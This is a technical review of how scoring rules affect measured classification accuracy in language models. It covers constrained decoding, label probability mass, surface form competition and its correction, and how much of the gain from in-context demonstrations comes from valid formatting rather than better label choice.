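Recent comparisons mostly use constrained decoding. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, from August 2026, is mainly about computing the token mask quickly, but it also tests the accuracy of six models on four datasets, with and without the mask. TREC has 42 labels for the type of answer a question calls for, such as "LOC:city". MASSIVE has 59 kinds of request to a digital assistant, Banking77 has 77 kinds of query to a bank, and CLINC150 has 150 kinds of request across ten subject areas.

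Constrained decoding had the highest accuracy in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. With unconstrained decoding, the valid-output rate reached 95% in only 8. The table shows five of the combinations, and its last column is the unconstrained accuracy divided by the valid-output rate.

| Model and dataset | Valid outputs without mask | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask | Accuracy among valid outputs |
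|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Banking77 | 6.6% | 4.8% | 24.8% | 73% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, CLINC150 | 10.4% | 8.8% | 32.8% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B, TREC | 42.5% | 23.0% | 37.6% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, Banking77 | 78.2% | 48.8% | 56.8% | 62% |
| Gemma3 12B, CLINC150 | 99.6% | 87.6% | 83.0% | 88% |

Qwen3-1.7B looks almost useless on Banking77 without the mask, but with it the model is right on about a quarter of the queries, compared with 1.3% for random guessing. The last column overstates the model's accuracy because it counts only the few valid outputs. Those were 73% correct, but most of them must have been answers to easy queries. If the mask didn't change those outputs, the masked model was right on only about 21% of the other queries.

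The count of 21 includes every combination in which a masked condition had the highest accuracy of the four tested. The model answered at once in two conditions and first wrote up to 300 tokens of reasoning in the other two, with and without the mask each time. The count therefore doesn't compare each run with the same run under a mask. For example, it includes Qwen3-8B on CLINC150 because reasoning with the mask got 73.8%, even though the mask lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 63.0% when the model answered at once.

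The paper tabulates 20 of the 24 combinations. When the model answered at once, the mask raised accuracy in 14 combinations, lowered it in 4 and made no difference in 2. Average accuracy rose from 56.3% to 60.1%. More than half of that gain comes from Qwen3-1.7B on Banking77 and CLINC150, and without those two combinations the average gain is 1.8 points.

Three of the four losses are on CLINC150, and they are too large for the mask alone to explain. A mask doesn't change valid greedy outputs, and 99.6% of Gemma3 12B's outputs on CLINC150 were valid, yet its accuracy fell by 4.6 points. The most likely explanation is the parser, which matched unconstrained outputs to the label set approximately, so an output could count as valid without being an exact label.

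Suppose a user wants to move an appointment, and the correct label is "calendar_update". Without the mask, the model writes "update_calendar", which an approximate match might accept. With the mask, "update" is allowed as a beginning because CLINC150 also has the label "update_playlist". The mask then blocks "calendar" and forces "playlist", so a nearly correct answer becomes a wrong one. Sequence scoring might have avoided the mistake because it compares complete labels before choosing one.

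The researchers also tested a mask that allows only valid labels on the 74,719 diagnosis codes that US hospitals use. With the mask, every output was a real code, but accuracy was 0%, the same as without it. On 1,500 invented product names, accuracy was 4% with the mask and 0% without it.

### Eleven models with almost no difference

Cook and Song (November 2026) found that the scoring rule hardly affected accuracy. Besides Banking77 and CLINC150, they used a fact-checking dataset with three labels (FEVER), a five-point sentiment scale (SST-5) and posts from 20 internet newsgroups. They left the two smallest Llama models out of their main averages. Over the other nine models, mean accuracy was 72.4% when the models wrote their answers freely and 72.3% with either masked greedy decoding or sequence scoring.

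Cook and Song also counted the individual items that changed, which matters because equal averages can hide large changes in both directions. Across the nine models, the mask turned a wrong or unreadable answer into a right one on at most 0.31% of the items in any dataset, and a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.78%. Both maximums occurred with Gemma 4 E2B on CLINC150. In most other cases the figures were below 0.1%.

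The results differed for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. The mask helped it on 1.66% of Banking77 queries and hurt it on 11.59%. On CLINC150, the figures were 3.00% and 6.07%. The losses probably come from the format of the answers. Cook and Song report that the free answers sometimes began with a bullet point, "Answer:" or other formatting. Their parser could still find a label after such an opening because it searched the text. The mask required the answer to begin with a label, even though every label may have been very improbable at that point.

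A mask doesn't always help a model that follows the format poorly. Qwen3-1.7B gained 20 points on Banking77 in the trie experiments, but Llama 3.2 1B lost 10 on the same dataset here. The effect depends on how the evaluator would have handled the badly formatted answers. A mask can recover many answers that the parser would have rejected, but if the parser can read them, the mask may replace a good answer with a forced guess.

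Results with JSON were less stable. Mean accuracy was 72.3% for free answers and 71.5% when Cook and Song supplied the opening of the reply and used masked greedy decoding. With Llama 3.2 1B on FEVER, the mask changed 32% of the items from wrong to right and 36% from right to wrong. These changes mostly offset each other, so accuracy fell by less than 4 points.

The method of scoring the labels affected accuracy more than whether the model was free to write something else. With JSON, dividing each label's log-probability by its length lowered mean accuracy to 68.1%. One model, Gemma 4 E4B, scored 50.8% under this rule and 71.5% with masked greedy decoding. As with MMLU in 2023, the largest gap was between two rules that restrict the model to the labels.

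### Why the two 2026 studies disagree

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B on Banking77 and CLINC150, which allows a fairly direct comparison.

| Qwen3-8B | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Trie experiments: accuracy without and with mask | 48.8%, 56.8% | 72.4%, 63.0% |
| Cook and Song: items newly right and newly wrong with mask | 0.03%, 0.00% | 0.02%, 0.05% |

On Banking77, the mask raised the score by 8 points in one study and by about one query in 3,000 in the other. Both studies used the same model and dataset, so neither model size nor the number of labels can explain the difference. The remaining explanations are the prompt, the parser, and possibly the model's settings.

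The prompts differ considerably. The trie experiments used a short plain-text prompt that asked for exactly one of the options and nothing else, listed the options once, separated by commas, gave the text and ended with "Answer:". Cook and Song used each model's own chat format. Their instructions gave the model an expert role, asked for "complete brevity" and listed the permitted labels, then repeated the labels immediately before the answer. Chat models are trained on that format, and the repeated list puts the exact spelling of each label close to where the model must produce it. With this prompt, even Gemma 4 E2B, one of the smaller models, failed to give a readable answer only 0.22% of the time.

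A side experiment with invented software tool names, such as "slack.get_user", also suggests that the prompt matters. When the researchers put the names in the prompt, every output was valid, even with 10,000 names. With another method, the model answered freely, apparently without the list, and never produced a valid name even though it could try again up to three times.

Reasoning may also be a factor. Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Cook and Song tested all their models without it. If the trie researchers left reasoning on in the runs meant to produce an immediate answer, some outputs would have begun with reasoning instead of a label. The effect can be severe. Without the mask, only 0.2% of outputs from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason first, were valid on one of the smaller label sets.

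Both parsers were lenient, but in different ways. Cook and Song searched the reply for a label, trying the longest labels first so that "very positive" wouldn't count as "positive". Their search would accept a label inside a sentence, while an approximate match between the whole output and the label set might reject that sentence because most of its words aren't in the label. The approximate match might also accept a misspelled label that the search would miss. This could account for some of the invalid outputs in the trie experiments and also for the answers that the mask appeared to spoil.

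Model size matters to some extent in the other results. Qwen3-1.7B produced far fewer valid outputs than Qwen3-8B on Banking77, and error rates in Cook and Song are generally lower for larger models, with exceptions among the mid-sized Qwen models. That study's main average excludes the two Llama models, but including them would only widen the gap between free and masked accuracy from less than 0.1 points to about 0.2, because the larger Llama model gained slightly from the mask.

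The share of valid outputs does not consistently fall as the number of labels rises. Mistral 7B had 42.5% valid outputs on TREC, which has 42 labels, and 77.4% on CLINC150, which has 150. TREC's labels are abbreviations with a colon in the middle, which a model is unlikely to write unless it copies them exactly. With the invented tool names, Qwen3-8B had 97% valid outputs for 500 names, 84% for 1,000, 89% for 2,000 and 98% for 5,000. In Cook and Song, most models handled 151 labels with almost no errors.

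The two studies are therefore compatible. h for whole labels is close to zero with a current model of moderate size, a chat prompt that lists the labels clearly, and a parser that can find them. It can exceed 20 points with a bare prompt or a very small model. Neither study varied the prompt and the parser separately, so how much each contributes is still unknown.

### Tests of the first token

A parser can find a label anywhere in a finished answer, so the results for whole labels are weak evidence of how often the first token is a label.

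In one set of runs, Cook and Song came closer to the single-token case by replacing each label with a one-token identifier such as a letter. Mean accuracy for the nine models was 67.1% with free answers and 66.7% with the mask. If both rules had looked at the same single token, accuracy with the mask would have been at least as high as with free answers. The parser must have found correct identifiers that weren't the first token, or that the model wrote in a form the mask excluded. If the prompts were the same, scoring the free answers by their first token alone would have given at most 66.7%, so the parser's leniency added at least 0.4 points on average.

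*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that asks a model to pick the moral of a fable from five lettered options. The main experiments take the first generated token as the answer, ignoring spaces and line breaks. To check this choice, Marcuzzo and colleagues ran 100 of the fables three times and scored each run both by the generated token and by the most probable of the five letters. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% by the generated token and 71.0% by the most probable letter, while GPT-4o scored 83.0% and 81.5%. Given these small differences on 100 items, they treat the two methods as equivalent.

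Marcuzzo and colleagues sampled tokens at a temperature of 1 instead of using greedy decoding, which weakens their comparison of the two scoring rules. A random draw can miss the correct letter even when that letter is the most probable token. It can also hit the correct letter when another token is more probable, which is how GPT-4o could score higher by the generated token. The comparison therefore measures the effect of random sampling together with the effect of invalid tokens. They chose this temperature because they reasoned that the two methods must give identical results at a temperature of zero. That is true only if the most probable token is always one of the five letters, which is the point in question. For GPT-4o, they found that the letters were consistently among the 20 most probable tokens, which is a much weaker condition.

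Other results on the same benchmark suggest that the equivalence depends on the prompt and the model. Most models lost accuracy when the prompt had no example, and DeepSeek V3 lost a lot, mainly because many of its answers had an invalid format. Marcuzzo and colleagues left the smaller models out of that comparison because those models didn't follow the format without an example.

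## Measurements of the probability given to the labels

Accuracy depends only on which label scored highest. The probabilities also show how far it led the other labels and how much probability went to tokens outside the label set. Researchers have used them to find out whether scoring only the labels can itself lead to the wrong choice, and whether a model that reliably produces labels can also tell the classes apart.

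### Synonyms that compete with the labels

Restricted scoring ignores every token outside the label set, but those tokens can still affect which label wins. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a language model is much more likely to write "bathtub". Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, any probability given to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath". If the model gives "bathtub" enough probability, "puddle" can score higher than "whirlpool bath", even though the model gave most of its probability to the right idea.

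Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, where a surface form is one particular way of writing a concept. In another of their examples, GPT-3 has to name the most populous nation in North America. It ranks "USA" above "Canada", but if the evaluator replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" ranks higher. The ranking changes because "U.S. of A." is a rarer string, even though the model's knowledge is the same.

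Their correction divides each option's probability by the probability it would have without the question:

score(y) = P(y given the question) / P(y given a short neutral text)

For the bath question, the neutral text is "? the answer is:". Suppose, with invented figures, that "puddle" has a probability of 2,000 in a million after the question and 10 in a million after the neutral text, while "whirlpool bath" has 400 and 0.2 in a million. Ordinary restricted scoring picks "puddle" because it is more probable after the question. But "puddle" is only 200 times as likely after the question as after the neutral text, while "whirlpool bath" is 2,000 times as likely. These ratios are the corrected scores, so corrected scoring picks "whirlpool bath", which is the right answer.

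Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. It raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another set of school science questions.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives one possible reason for such losses. An option that answers many questions has a high probability even without the question, so dividing by that probability lowers its score. In a science quiz, this might lower the score of "water" even when it is the right answer.

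In ordinary classification, the label set and each label's denominator are the same for every item, so the correction changes each label's score by a fixed factor. It can't adjust for synonyms that are likely for one review but not another. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with two sentiment labels, the correction raised the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model tested from 53.7% to 72.3%. That gain must come from removing a constant bias towards one label. The bias may have come from competition from synonyms, or simply from a difference in how common the two label words are.

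### A limit on what synonyms can do

The amount of competition from synonyms is hard to measure directly because nobody can list every synonym of every label. Wiegreffe and colleagues put an upper bound on it using label mass, which they call "probability mass on answer choices". If the label mass is m, the total probability of all the synonyms is at most 1 − m.

Let p₁ be the probability of the top-ranked label and p₂ that of the runner-up. In the worst case, everything outside the label set consists of synonyms for the runner-up. Counting them in its favor would raise it to p₂ + (1 − m). If that is still less than p₁, synonyms can't have changed the prediction. The condition is therefore

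1 − m < p₁ − p₂.

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, so the label mass is 0.90. Even if "puddle" received the remaining 0.10, it would reach only 0.45, which is below 0.55.

An item that fails the condition may still be free of competition. In the film review from earlier, "positive" has a probability of 0.24 and "negative" has 0.08. The gap of 0.16 is much smaller than the 0.68 outside the label set, so the item fails. But most of the 0.68 belongs to "The" and "It", which aren't synonyms of either label.

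With single-token labels, the condition also guarantees a valid output, because if p₁ is larger than p₂ plus the total probability outside the label set, it is larger than the probability of any single token outside the set. But an output can be valid when the condition fails, so a valid output doesn't prove that restricted scoring chose the concept to which the model gave the most probability. For example, if two labels have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, the output is valid because all other tokens share only 0.15. If those tokens are all synonyms of the second label, its concept has a total probability of 0.55.

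### Label mass and accuracy under different prompts

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured label mass and restricted accuracy for six models on three multiple-choice datasets. Three were base models, namely Meta's OPT 30B and the early GPT-3 models curie and davinci. The other three were davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-003 and Google's FLAN-T5, which had further training, mostly on following instructions. The test used 500 questions from OpenbookQA, 500 from CommonsenseQA and 1,140 from MMLU.

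Each model received the questions in three formats, with 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 demonstrations. One format gave only the question, and another also listed the options in a sentence. In both, the evaluator compared the probabilities of the full answers. The third format put each option on a separate line with a letter, and the evaluator compared only the probabilities of the letters.

On MMLU, listing the answer options in a prompt with no demonstrations and no question raised the average label mass from 0% to 67.23%. Accuracy was between 24% and 30% with and without the list, close to the 25% expected from guessing, since the models couldn't see the question. Adding the question then raised label mass by only about 3 points on average, but accuracy by about 12. So the list mainly showed the models which strings counted as answers, and the question mainly affected how they ranked those strings.

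The table shows results for four of the models on CommonsenseQA with eight demonstrations. Each cell gives the average label mass, then the accuracy. Random guessing would get 20% accuracy.

| Model | Question only | Options in a sentence | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 8.7%, 64.0% | 86.0%, 35.4% | 98.9%, 20.8% |
| curie | 8.4%, 62.3% | 79.3%, 40.1% | 99.3%, 21.2% |
| davinci | 12.0%, 71.3% | 87.6%, 57.3% | 99.4%, 53.7% |
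| text-davinci-003 | 21.0%, 77.4% | 94.1%, 82.0% | 99.9%, 81.8% |

Label mass rises from left to right for every model. Accuracy rises slightly for text-davinci-003 and collapses for OPT 30B and curie.

OPT 30B with lettered options is the clearest example of how a model can reliably produce valid labels without choosing well among them. Its average label mass was 98.92%, which means, by the limit that follows from the K/(K + 1) threshold, that at least 93.5% of its outputs were valid. Its accuracy was within a percentage point of guessing.

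The same row also shows that low label mass does not mean a model lacks skill. When OPT 30B saw only the question, it gave the listed answers less than 9% of its probability but still ranked the right one first 64% of the time.

For each model and dataset, Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between label mass and accuracy across prompts. It ranged from −0.91 for OPT 30B on CommonsenseQA to 1.00 for FLAN-T5 on all three datasets. For davinci, it was −0.62 on CommonsenseQA and 0.78 on OpenbookQA.

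These correlations are weaker evidence about label mass itself than they seem, because they mostly reflect differences between the three formats. Label mass changes much more between formats than with extra demonstrations. The lettered format also changes the task, since the model has to connect each letter with its option. In Hugging Face's comparison of MMLU programs, the weakest models also did better with full answers than with letters. The lettered format probably lowered OPT 30B's accuracy because the model couldn't use the letters, and separately raised its label mass. FLAN-T5, by contrast, had an advantage because its training data included OpenbookQA and CommonsenseQA, which gave it practice choosing from listed options.

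### When the correction helps

The condition on synonyms helps explain when dividing by the probability without the question is worthwhile. With eight demonstrations and only the question in the prompt, between 0.9% and 10.6% of MMLU items met the condition, depending on the model. Synonyms could in principle have changed nearly all the other predictions. With lettered options, between 89% and 99.8% of items met it, so the division had little to correct.

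When the prompt gave only the question, the correction nearly always raised accuracy. With eight demonstrations on OpenbookQA, it raised OPT 30B's accuracy from 34.2% to 55.8% and text-davinci-003's from 46.0% to 68.0%. With lettered options on MMLU, the correction lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy from 67.4% to 53.2% and FLAN-T5's from 55.8% to 39.7%. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend using the correction with no options in the prompt for base models, and lettered options with no correction for instruction-tuned models.

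It is still unclear whether the gains come from reduced competition between synonyms. The correction also removes any general preference for common or short answers, which would raise accuracy on some datasets even if no label had a synonym. The corrected scores aren't probabilities and can exceed 1, so they can't be used to compare the total probability of the labels before and after the correction.

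A newer correction uses a similar idea. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared the letters A to D for 22 open models on questions whose options differ in fame. The concern is that a model may pick a famous name over a correct but obscure one. Synonyms are not a problem here because the labels are letters. The method estimates how much of an option's score comes from its popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, and divides that part out.

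When all three wrong options were more popular than the right one, the correction raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8%. This is much weaker evidence for the correction than the size of the gain suggests, because the right answer in that version of the test is always the least popular option, and a program that used only page views could score 100%. With randomly chosen wrong options, the gain was 7.2 points. Before the correction, the models did about as well against the popular wrong options (43.8%) as against random ones (42.5%), so the popularity of the wrong options alone doesn't seem to have lowered accuracy much.

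Five of the models first answered questions without options. On the questions they got right, they then chose the correct letter only 52.0% of the time when the wrong options were all more popular than the correct one. A wrong choice therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the answer, even under restricted scoring, which rules out every invalid output.

### Larger models and the wrong options

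The probability of the correct label is the product of two quantities, the label mass and the correct label's share of it:

P(correct label) = m × s.

For the film review, the correct label's probability (0.24) is the total probability of all the labels (0.32) times the correct label's share of that total (0.75). Restricted accuracy depends only on this share and on how the wrong labels divide the rest of the total. A model can therefore give the correct label more probability and still do no better at the task, if the wrong labels gain as much.

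Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied how this affects developers' attempts to predict a large model's test performance from the results of smaller ones. They used five families of base models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question and each family, they calculated the correlation between a model's score and its compute, the amount of calculation used to train it.

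The researchers also measured each question's correlation with compute for several other scores, each derived from the one before. On ARC Challenge, a harder companion to ARC Easy, the log-probability of the correct option over the whole vocabulary had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to 1 reduced that share to about 40%. Converting the rescaled probabilities to right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The scores mostly ranked in the same order on other benchmarks and model families.

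The drop comes from the wrong options, which first affect the score when the probabilities are rescaled. Taking the log doesn't cause it, since the log doesn't change the ranking of the models. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.010 and the three wrong ones 0.008, 0.001 and 0.001. The correct option has half of the total, so the model's answer is right. A larger model gives the correct option 0.020 and the strongest wrong option 0.028, with the other two still at 0.001. The correct option's probability has doubled, but its share has dropped from 50% to 40% and the answer is now wrong.

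Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. This makes sense, since a model that has learned what a science answer looks like will assign more probability to all four options. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

These fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another doesn't affect the answer when both are far less probable than the top option, but it can change the answer when one of them is almost as probable. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that forecasting accuracy requires a separate prediction for each wrong option on each question.

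The wrong options add noise for someone forecasting a model's score, but they are necessary for testing whether the model can tell the classes apart. The vocabulary-wide score may be easier to predict partly because it also rises when a model learns the style of the answers. Using that score to measure classification would mix label mass back in.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments are old, and the largest study of label mass used some that OpenAI no longer offers. In measurements from 2026, label mass is often high in instruction-tuned models but can still be close to zero. It also still predicts accuracy poorly.

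The most detailed figures come from Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*. They tested models that take video as well as text. Each model saw a video and two statements, labeled A and B, and had to pick the true one. In the test below, the false statement always denied an event in the video. Accuracy is computed by comparing only A and B, so guessing would get 50%.

| Model and input | Label mass | Top token is a label | Restricted accuracy |
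|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B, video | 100.0% | 100% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, video | 100.0% | 100% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, no video | 100.0% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Molmo2-8B, video | 100.0% | 100% | 30.6% |
| GLM-4.5V, video | 0.8% | 0% | 61.1% |

Qwen and GLM had almost the same restricted accuracy with video, but their label masses were at opposite extremes. Under unrestricted scoring, Qwen's accuracy would have stayed at 61.4% and GLM's would have been zero. For GLM, h (the share of items that only restricted scoring marks correct) was 61 points.

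A model can do very badly even when every output is valid. Without the video, Qwen scored 2.9%, which is too far below 50% to be guessing. It nearly always picked the statement that the event didn't occur, which is a reasonable response to missing footage, but the test is designed so that this answer is wrong.

GLM's label mass was low because of where the researchers read the probabilities. When they moved to the position where GLM writes its letter, its label mass on the same test rose from 0.8% to 94.9%. Accuracy rose only from 61.1% to 63.3%, so GLM had ranked A and B nearly as well at the original position, where both were very improbable. In a simpler task that replaced the video with a written description, GLM's label mass at the original position was 0.9%, but GLM still got every pair of questions right.

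The ranking isn't always so stable. Without the video, the same move raised GLM's accuracy from 42.0% to 51.0%. So low label mass is a good reason to check the position and the prompt, but it isn't enough to determine whether the restricted score is wrong or by how much. In their main comparisons, Weng and Huang use only the corrected positions, where the two letters have at least 87% of each model's probability when the video is included.

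Text models also vary in how much probability they give to the labels. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires with five answer options to 13 instruction-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters. Most put 10% to 15% of their probability outside the options, despite instructions to answer only with an option. Size didn't have a consistent effect. In the Ministral-3 family, the share outside the options rose from about 18% in the smallest model to over 30% in the two larger ones, while in the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3 it was below 2.2%.

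Schwager and colleagues measured consistency instead of accuracy because a questionnaire has no right answers. They rephrased the instructions and statements and changed the option symbols without changing the meaning, then measured how far the answers moved on the five-point scale. At 8B, the average shift was 0.63 points for Qwen3 and 0.64 for Ministral-3. At 14B, it was 0.58 for Qwen3 and 0.59 for Ministral-3. Irrelevant wording affected the two families' choices among the options by almost the same amount, even though the probability they put outside the options differed more than tenfold.

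The range is wider still when the model has a freer choice. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports the probability that a model asked to choose a number will give a valid one. With 30 numbers available, this probability ranged from 0.211 to nearly 1 in the instruction-tuned set-ups that the researchers kept. It was below 0.0001 in one set-up with Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the researchers wrote the start of the reply.

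None of these studies repeats the design of Wiegreffe and colleagues, who measured accuracy under each of several prompt formats, so they can't show whether the correlations from 2023 have changed. In models up to three years newer, they do find the same separation between producing a label and choosing the right one.

Some researchers now report label mass as a routine check. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) keeps two versions of a model's confidence in its answer letter, one taken from the first-token probabilities and one rescaled to the letters alone. The rescaled version leaves out the probability the model assigned to spaces, punctuation and the openings of longer replies. A wide gap between the two shows that much of the probability went to these other tokens.

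Researchers who find a low label mass can compare the restricted result with what the model writes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measured whether a model treats something as real by comparing the probabilities of two answer words. The two words sometimes had only a small part of the total probability. To see whether this distorted the results, the researchers drew eight written answers for each prompt, had another model sort them into "real" and "not real", and compared the proportions with the rescaled probabilities.

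A fixed cut-off is simpler but can mislead. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the valid answers among the five most probable tokens, and excludes results with a total below 0.90 from analyses that need the full distribution. This is sensible for studying how probability is spread over the answers, although a model that divides its probability evenly among many valid numbers would also fall below the cut-off. If the same cut-off had been used to decide whether to trust a classifier's restricted accuracy, it would have rejected GLM's perfect score on the written descriptions and accepted Qwen's 2.9%.

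## Experiments that change the examples in the prompt

Demonstrations often raise a model's accuracy. The model might learn from them how to tell the classes apart, or only which words to answer with. Unrestricted accuracy rises in either case, so it can't distinguish these explanations. If the two columns of the invented 1,000-item test were swapped, unrestricted accuracy would rise from 16% to 48% while restricted accuracy stayed at 76%.

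In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B sort 200 news articles into four topics. One demonstration raised its unrestricted F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy that gives every class equal weight, from 0.53 to 0.86. They infer that the model could already classify the articles and lacked only the answer format. That may be right, but the score would also have risen if the demonstration had made the model better at choosing a topic. A restricted score near 0.86 without demonstrations would support their explanation, while one near 0.53 would count against it.

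### Splitting the gain into three parts

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, tried to measure how much each cause contributed to the gain. They compared models' answers to the same test items with no demonstrations and with five chosen at random. The four instruction-tuned models were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. The nine datasets had two to six labels each and covered sentiment, paraphrase, hate speech, news topics, question type, and whether one sentence follows from another. They reported Llama 2 results for only seven datasets because its safety training interfered with the two hate-speech tests.

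A program searched each written answer for a label or a known variant of one and sorted the answers into three groups. Some answers were outside the label set, such as "neutral" on a test that allows only "positive" and "negative". Others were labels in a form the program didn't recognize, such as "no-entailment" for "non-entailment". The rest were valid.

Only a valid answer can be correct. Long and colleagues could therefore assign every gained or lost correct answer to one of three terms, where N is the number of test items:

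label-set term = (outside the set before, correct after − correct before, outside the set after) / N

form term = (unrecognized before, correct after − correct before, unrecognized after) / N

discrimination term = (wrong before, correct after − correct before, wrong after) / N, counting only items with valid answers both times

The three terms add up to the change in unrestricted accuracy. Here is an invented example with 100 film reviews.

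| Answer without demonstrations | Reviews | Correct without | Correct with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Outside the label set | 25 | 0 | 18 |
| Unrecognized form | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 48 | 78 |

The first row doesn't show every change. With demonstrations, the model corrects five wrong labels, changes three right labels to wrong ones, and replaces two other right labels with "mixed", which is outside the label set. The label-set term is (18 − 2)/100, or 16 points, the form term is 12 points, and the discrimination term is (5 − 3)/100, or 2 points. These add up to the full gain of 30 points.

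The real averages have the same pattern. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Label-set term | Form term | Discrimination term | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 14.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 | 8.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 17.0 |

Most of the gain came from producing valid labels. The most extreme case was Mistral on TREC, a dataset of question types, where the label-set term was 57 points. The discrimination term was negative for at least one model on eight of the nine datasets, and it was −16.6 for ChatGPT on one of the hate-speech tests.

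Choices can change even when the discrimination term is small. Among the items where ChatGPT gave a valid answer both times, 13.1% went from wrong to right and 10.4% from right to wrong. Some of these answers would have changed even without demonstrations, because Long and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.

The terms in the table should add up to the reported gain, but for ChatGPT they add up to only 14.9 of the 19.3 points. Most of the shortfall comes from the two paraphrase datasets. On one of them, MRPC, ChatGPT's accuracy rose by 36.3 points, although only 11.8% of its answers had been invalid. At least 24.6 points must have come from items that already had valid answers, yet the published discrimination term is 9.5. Llama 2's paraphrase results have the same problem. Some of these figures must be wrong. If the accuracies are right, ChatGPT's average discrimination term is at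 least 3.4 points, not 0.9, which is still less than the label-set term but no longer negligible.

### Skill hidden behind invalid answers

A more basic weakness of the formula is that its discrimination term covers only items with valid answers both times, so it leaves out any change in how the model ranks the labels on the other items.

In the invented example, 40 reviews had invalid answers without demonstrations, and 30 of them became correct with demonstrations. The formula counts all 30 under the label-set and form terms. If the model already ranked the correct label first on those 30, the demonstrations only brought out an existing skill. But if it ranked the correct label first on only 20 of the 40, as expected by chance, the demonstrations also improved its choices on ten reviews, which the discrimination term does not count.

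Restricted accuracy would reveal the difference. Assume that the two reviews now labeled "mixed" still have the correct label ranked above the wrong one. Restricted accuracy then rises from 78% to 80% in the first case and from 68% to 80% in the second. In general,

change in restricted accuracy = change in unrestricted accuracy + change in h,

where h is again the share of items that only restricted scoring marks right. In the first case h falls from 30% to 2%, which cancels 28 of the 30 points. In the second it falls from 20% to 2% and cancels only 18.

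The discrimination term can also overstate the change in restricted accuracy. If the model had ranked the correct label first on 36 of the 40 hidden reviews, the demonstrations would have lowered restricted accuracy from 84% to 80%, even though the term is positive. So the term is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the change. Long and colleagues worked from written answers, which don't show how a model ranked the labels when it wrote something other than a label.

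Like accuracy among valid outputs, the discrimination term may also come mostly from easy items, which leave less room for improvement.

### Making the answers valid first

One way to avoid the problem is to get valid answers before adding demonstrations. The original prompts made this unlikely because they didn't name the labels. On TREC, the instruction was only to identify the type of a question. Given a question about how far Denver is from Aspen, one model answered "Question (Q) - Information Request" instead of the expected label, "numerical value". The label-set terms are large partly because of this choice of prompt.

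Long and colleagues repeated the test with the labels listed in the instruction. Each cell gives the valid-output rate, then the unrestricted accuracy.

| Model | Labels named, no demonstrations | Labels named, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.4%, 73.6% | 99.6%, 73.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 99.4%, 73.8% | 99.0%, 74.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.0%, 73.0% | 98.0%, 76.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.9%, 63.2% | 98.3%, 74.8% |

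The first two rows are better evidence for the paper's conclusion than the decomposition. About 99% of the answers were valid with and without demonstrations, so invalid answers could lower measured accuracy only slightly, and average accuracy changed by less than a point. Accuracy still rose on some datasets and fell on others. ChatGPT gained 7.7 points on TREC and lost 4.6 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

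Demonstrations did improve some of Llama 2's choices. With the labels named, its accuracy on MRPC rose by 18.4 points, but only 10.3% of its answers had been invalid, so at least 8 points must have come from items that already had valid answers.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) found larger gains with a newer small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The instructions named the labels, and the accuracies count only valid answers. Eight demonstrations raised average accuracy across eight datasets from 69.5% to 79.3%. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 77.6%. None of the answers were invalid without demonstrations, so the demonstrations must have changed which label the model chose.

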